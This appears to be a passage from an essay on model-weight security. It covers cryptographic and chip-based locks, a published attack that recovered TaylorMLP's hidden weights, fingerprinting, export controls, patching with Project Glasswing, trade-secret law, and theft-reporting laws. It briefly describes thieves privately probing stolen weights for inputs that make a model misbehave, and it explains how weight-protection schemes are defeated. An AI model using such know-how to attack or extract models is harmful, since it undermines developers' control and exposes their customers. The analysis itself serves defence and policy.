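OML stands for "open-access, monetizable and loyal". It is meant to let people run a model on their own computers while the owner keeps control of each use. To ask a question *x*, the user first sends the owner *h*(*x*), a short code computed from the question. The owner combines the code with a secret key and returns a token. The model should answer well only when it receives both the question and the matching token, so the owner could revoke a user's access by refusing to issue tokens.

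A thief could delete an ordinary software check, so Cheng and colleagues want to build the check so deeply into the model's calculations that removing it would ruin the model. They assume the attacker can inspect and change everything in the model file and obtain a limited number of valid tokens.

They prove that no such scheme can be perfect against an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited tokens, because the attacker could collect enough answers to train an imitation. Under certain mathematical assumptions, the number of answers this takes is roughly proportional to 1/*ε*², where *ε* is now the imitation's average squared error, so halving the error takes about four times as many answers. The owner therefore has to limit how many answers each user gets, which is awkward if a paying customer wants millions.

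Cheng and colleagues also prove that indistinguishability obfuscation, a very strong way of rewriting a program to hide how it works, would make a secure scheme possible if someone could apply it to the model. They treat this as an ideal and look for practical substitutes. Ordinary obfuscation, which makes a program confusing to read, adds almost no computation, but it has no proof of security, and a dedicated attacker may still work out how the program works.

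A scheme called TaylorMLP shows the danger of relying on a lock without such a proof. Its designers wanted to let people run a language model without seeing some of its original weights. They also made the released version up to eight times slower, so that the owner could reserve the fast one for authorised users. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes*, recovered at least 99.76% of the hidden weights in each of six models, to within 1% of their true values. For the largest model, which had 13 billion weights, the recovery took less than ten minutes on a computer without a graphics chip and cost 22 cents. Yang and colleagues add that a developer can't easily switch an already released model to a different scheme.

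### When the weights are already unlocked

Once usable weights are in memory that the thief controls, the thief can save them as an ordinary file. That file will run without the key, the chip or the token, so the owner can't stop it by refusing to issue more of them. Hard locks have this weakness because the approved computer unscrambles all the weights as it loads them. A trusted execution environment avoids it only as long as the chip keeps the thief out.

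The developer also needs readable weights for its own work, because training constantly changes them and researchers examine and modify them. Locking customers' copies does not protect the original from someone inside the developer's network. A lock might have stopped a customer's employee from leaking Mistral's model, but it would not have prevented the NovelAI leak, which came from the company's own repositories. Meta could have locked LLaMA too, but the researchers who received it wanted to study and modify the weights.

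### Chips that need a licence

Another idea is to put the verifier in the chip instead of the file. The chip would work only while it had a current licence, a short dated message signed by the chip maker or a government. The chip would check the signature with a built-in public key and the date with a built-in clock. The issuer would disable the chip by not renewing its licence.

Like an expiring certificate, a chip would keep working until its current licence ran out, even if the licensor wanted to cut it off sooner. Checking one signature a month takes almost no computing, but a fault in the licensing service could shut down legitimate data centres.

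The licensor would be revoking only a chip, so the stolen file would still run on any chip without the check, including those already sold. The licensor would also have to find out which chips the thief was using, because a chip does much the same multiplications whichever model it runs. A thief with physical possession of the chip could also try to tamper with the clock or the check.

The table compares the methods. The sizes are those of the largest models on which researchers tested the lock itself.

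| Method | What someone can withdraw, and who | Overhead | Largest model tested | Attacker assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted weights on approved chips | Key or permission, by the owner | Moderate | Design only | Controls the computer but can't break into the chip |
| Fully homomorphic encryption | Decryption of answers, by the owner | 1,000 to 100,000 times slower | Design only | Controls the computer but lacks the owner's key |
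| Hard lock | Nothing | Seconds at loading for a small model | About 11 million weights | Has the file but no approved chip |
| Soft lock | Nothing | None once locked | About 110 million weights | Has the file but no approved chip |
| Secret patch | Nothing in an existing copy | Minimal | About 140 million weights | Has the file but not the patch |
| Ideal OML | Tokens, by the owner | Depends on the design | Design only | Can change the whole file and obtain some tokens |
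| Licensed chip | Licence, by the chip maker or a government | Very small in principle | Does not depend on the model | Has the chip but can't alter it |

### Location checks in the US defence bill

As of 5 December 2026, the US Congress was considering the Chip Security Act, a more modest measure that would help find smuggled chips but not switch them off. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and a House committee passed a version in March 2026. That version, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department up to a year after the law takes effect to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. The mechanism would have to help verify whether anyone has illegally diverted a chip.

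Companies might not have to change the chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company statements and signals from the chips among the options. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that the text calls for "periodic" inspections, when only random ones would stop smugglers from preparing. That concern is fair, though the department could still make the inspections random.

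Signals from the chip would be harder to evade. For example, a server in a known place could send the chip a query and time its signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within ten milliseconds, the chip must be less than about 1,500 kilometres away.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Congressman Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet the requirements. Newsroom America reports that Foster had nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not comment. A later announcement by Nvidia makes Foster's account more believable. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 30 November Nvidia said it would require foreign companies that rent out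 its chips to use software that can track the chips for government audits.

On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for adding a group of chip bills to the annual defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed and lists the Chip Security Act among the bills. The final text was still to come, and the Act was not yet law.

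A check on a chip's location doesn't detect which model the chip is running, so a thief who ran a stolen model in an approved data centre would pass.

### Fingerprints and watermarks

Watermarks and fingerprints can't stop a stolen model from running, but they may help its owner recognise it. An owner can hide a watermark, like Mistral's, in the model's weights or output. A fingerprint is a secret question that the owner has trained the model to answer in an unusual way.

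OML 1.0, the version that Cheng and colleagues consider ready to use, relies on fingerprints instead of blocking unauthorised answers. They added about 1,000 fingerprints to a language model with roughly seven billion weights, with little loss of accuracy. In tests with up to 2,000 fingerprints, at least about half survived further training on ordinary data.

Companies that host the model would pay a deposit and agree to report every use. Inspectors would then send the secret questions, and a host that gave the telltale answer without reporting the query would lose its deposit. If a host leaves a share *α* of queries unreported, the chance of catching it with *n* questions is

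1 − (1 − *α*)ⁿ

If a host hides 10% of its queries, an inspector who asks 50 questions has a 99.5% chance of catching it. That gives a licensed company good reason to be honest, but a thief has paid no deposit and can keep the model on a private network where no inspector can question it.

Marks are also imperfect evidence of ownership. Yang and colleagues note that existing marks tend to survive ordinary retraining but offer no strong guarantee against someone trying to defeat them. Sutton and colleagues showed that anyone with the weights can add a new mark to a finished model without retraining it. A thief could therefore mark the stolen copy and claim to have made it. The real owner would then need other evidence to settle the dispute, such as a trusted timestamp showing that its marked version existed first.

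## What can still be limited after the weights are gone?

A developer that discovers its weights have been stolen can't disable the copy, but it can replace the systems around the model and help likely victims prepare. Governments can restrict the thief's supply of chips, and courts may be able to stop some people from using the file. RAND considered it important to plan for such a theft, but its study covered only prevention.

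These responses start only when someone notices the theft, which may take a long time. A customer alerted Microsoft to its stolen signing key, but a thief who runs stolen weights on a private network may never touch a system that anyone else monitors.

### Replacing credentials and the live model

The developer first has to close the route the thief used and rotate every credential the thief could have reached. The credentials are keys, so this part of the recovery works as it did at Hugging Face. These steps protect the developer's other models and its customers' data but don't affect the stolen copy.

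The developer may also need to replace the model it offers to customers, because the thief can study the same weights in private to find inputs that make the model misbehave. Someone without the weights has to look for such inputs through an account, which the developer can close if it notices the attempts. The danger is greatest for customers who let the model act for them, for instance by reading incoming email or approving refunds.

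OpenAI's return to an earlier version of GPT-4o showed that a developer can change which weights its service uses. After a theft, replacing the weights makes some of what the thief has learned useless against the live service. How much depends on how different the replacement is from the stolen model. If the developer only trains the stolen model a little further, most of the weights will hardly change and many weaknesses will probably survive. A separately trained model is safer, though some weaknesses carry over even between models from different companies.

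Filters are quicker to change than the model. They run separately from it, so a thief who took only the weights can't test them in private. The developer can make them stricter while it prepares a new model, though stricter filters also block more legitimate requests.

Replacing the model also disrupts customers, who have tested their software with the old one and may get different answers from the new one. A developer might put off replacement to avoid disruption, which is also why Microsoft stopped rotating its consumer keys. The developer could instead go back to an older model that the thief didn't take, but customers would lose some capability.

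### Limiting the thief's chips

Suppose the stolen model has a trillion weights, each stored in one byte. It needs

1,000,000,000,000 × 1 byte = 1,000 gigabytes

Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a server with eight of them has 1,128 gigabytes. The model fits, with 128 gigabytes left for the text it is working on. If the thief rounds the weights to half a byte each, four chips can hold them.

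The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China. Restrictions like these limit how many copies of a stolen model can run at once, but they can't realistically stop a government or a large company from obtaining one server and running a copy on it.

In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, written for Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the size of that limit. They counted the cooling units in satellite images of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia to estimate how much power its computers could use. From this and Huawei's chip sales, they estimated that the site has as much computing power as 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. It is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China. The largest in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power.

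An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100 and differs mainly in its memory. By speed alone, the Huawei site therefore matches about 10,000 of the eight-chip servers in the example, and Colossus 2 matches about 140,000. Even 10,000 copies of a leading model would be a lot, especially since each can handle several requests at once.

Whether the gap protects anyone depends on what the thief wants to do. Serving hundreds of millions of users takes a huge number of chips, but attacking one organisation takes far fewer. About 700 AI agents took part in the break-in at Hugging Face. If one server could run ten such agents, an attack of that size would need 70 servers, or 560 chips, which is less than 1% of the Huawei site's estimated capacity.

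A shortage of chips slows down a thief who wants to catch up with the developer, because chips that are running the stolen model can't also be training a new one or testing research ideas. It does much less against a thief who wants the model for a few dangerous tasks.

Stricter export rules would also come too late to affect the chips a thief already has. Huawei had sold about 907,000 of its Ascend 910C chips by the end of March 2026, according to Cottier and Bye, and refusing a licence would not disable them. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that holds a model's weights, to fall from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028. Over the same period, it expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of that memory to grow from nearly three times to nine. Huawei's chips might then hold many more copies of a stolen model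 but run each one more slowly than Nvidia's would.

Selling China more chips would have a faster effect. The Council on Foreign Relations, which favours keeping the controls, estimates that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. Those three million chips could hold 375,000 copies of the model in the example.

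### Hardening the targets

If the stolen model is good at hacking, software makers can try to fix the flaws it would find before the thief exploits them. The developer is well placed to help because it has the same model and can let defenders use it.

The best evidence on how well this works comes from Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic was preparing for other companies to develop similar models, but defenders would have much the same task after a theft.

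Finding flaws was quick. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software in the first month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. One flaw it found was in wolfSSL, a security library used by billions of devices. The flaw would have let an attacker forge certificates and impersonate a bank's website, and wolfSSL's developers have since fixed it.

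Repairs were much slower, particularly in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. By the May update, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had repaired 75. A serious flaw took two weeks to repair on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Businesses repaired their own code faster, fixing more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a publicly available Claude model.

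The figures looked worse by November. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings but only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger. Since early September, Anthropic had added almost 12,000 findings and just 15 fixes. VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, called this a "staggering failure". The security expert Bruce Schneier had already criticised Anthropic for withholding details in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, where he also noted that hardly any of the flaws had been repaired.

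*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) breaks down the 7,349 findings listed individually in the ledger. Of the 5,276 that were not duplicates or withdrawn, Anthropic had reported 4,866 without recording a fix, had not yet reported 193, and listed 217 as fixed. About 4% of the reported flaws therefore had a recorded fix. Dividing the 217 fixes by all 37,966 findings makes the programme look worse than it was, because maintainers had not yet heard about most of those findings.

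The true share is probably higher. Anthropic warned in May that it misses some repairs because maintainers don't always announce them. VulnCheck traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic, twice the number of fixes in the ledger. The ledger also seems to leave out much of what partners repaired in their own products, since Mozilla's 271 fixes alone exceed its total.

Even so, checking and repairing flaws is the bottleneck. Anthropic said in October that it had found more than 29,000 possible flaws but had manually reviewed only about 6,000. By then it had also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for them, which moved the checking to people who were already busy. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports and had gone through 34 by early November. Of those, 19 were not security flaws and six were minor.

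VulnCheck knew of attackers exploiting only two of the 442 flaws, and took this as a sign that the danger had been exaggerated. It might also mean that defenders fixed the flaws first, or that few attackers had a comparable model, a protection that a theft would remove.

After a theft, giving defenders access to the model would be easier than fixing the flaws it finds. The thief can exploit a flaw as soon as the stolen copy finds it, while defenders have to confirm it, write a fix and get users to install it. The developer could help more by paying people to do that work, starting with the most widely used software.

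### Going to court

Weights can be a trade secret. The first version of New York's RAISE Act, an AI safety law, includes a typical definition (New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025)). Information qualifies if it is valuable because other people don't generally know it and can't easily obtain it by proper means, and if its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep it secret. Weights on a developer's guarded servers fit this definition well.

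In the United States, the owner of a stolen trade secret can sue for damages and ask for an injunction, a court order that forbids someone from using the secret or passing it on. Prosecutors can also bring charges, which carry a maximum sentence of 10 years in prison, or 15 if the thief meant to benefit a foreign government.

An injunction works best against a company that operates openly. A start-up that built its product on stolen weights would have to stop or risk losing its business. Intel similarly expected the threat of legal action to keep manufacturers from exploiting the leaked HDCP key. An injunction does little against an anonymous group or a foreign intelligence agency. Prosecution can punish an insider and deter others, but it doesn't retrieve files the insider has already passed on.

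Publication weakens the owner's position further. Once anyone can download the weights, their value no longer comes from secrecy, and a court order against one more person would protect very little. The same problem arose with DeCSS, a program that removed the copy protection from DVDs and appeared online in 1999. The organisation that licensed the protection obtained an order against people who had posted the program. In 2004 a California appeals court overturned the order in *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner*, because so many people had copied the program by the time of the order that the protection method was probably no longer secret.

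The court also said that a brief or obscure posting does not necessarily destroy a trade secret. A developer may therefore keep its rights if it gets a file removed within an hour, but may lose them if removal takes weeks. The original thief can still owe damages after publication, but strangers who download the file later are much harder to pursue. The owner's legal rights are most secure if the thief keeps the weights hidden, but the owner is then least likely to know whom to sue.

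### What the rules require

A certificate authority that receives evidence of a stolen key has 24 hours to revoke the certificate. An AI developer cannot revoke stolen weights, so California, New York and the European Union instead require or encourage developers to report thefts to the authorities. The California and New York laws cover very few thefts.

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. It requires them to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, according to *California SB 53* (2025) in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws. A theft of weights counts as one only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The law separately covers catastrophes, such as certain incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause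 over $1 billion in damage.

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. This deadline also applies only to critical safety incidents, so a developer that discovered the theft of its best model, with no sign yet that anyone had been hurt, would apparently not have to report it under either deadline.

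New York nearly adopted a broader rule. The RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to report a theft of weights within 72 hours if the incident showed an increased risk of critical harm, even if no one had been hurt. The governor signed the act that December after negotiating changes, and a replacement bill in the New York State Senate (2026) repealed the earlier text and adopted California's definition almost word for word.

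New York's law kept the 72-hour reporting deadline. According to the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. When the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, New York will require faster reports than California, but for the same narrow set of thefts.

The European Union's rules are broader. Its AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to report serious incidents and keep their models secure, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. The code sets a reporting deadline of five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, according to the law firm BCLP.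 The theft of a leading model's weights would normally be a serious breach even if nobody was hurt. The legal duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Required action | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
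| CA/Browser Forum rules | Evidence that someone has compromised a certificate's private key | 24 hours | Revoke the certificate | In force |
| California's SB 53 | Theft of weights that results in death or bodily injury | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | Report to the authorities | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Theft of weights that results in death or bodily injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | Report to the authorities | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
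| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Report to the EU's AI Office | Voluntary, but the law behind it is in force |

A report can still be useful, because a government can warn likely targets or look into the thief's chip supply, which a developer can't easily do alone. California's rule comes too late for this, since it applies only after someone has been hurt. Both American laws exempt the reports from public records requests. That protects sensitive details, but a hospital or power company at risk may hear of the theft only if the authorities choose to warn it.

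Companies that follow the European code must also send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). This schedule suits a stolen key, which stops being a danger once verifiers reject it. With stolen weights, it is harder to say when the incident is over. The developer could reasonably call it resolved after blocking the access the thief used and replacing the live model, even though the stolen copy would still work.
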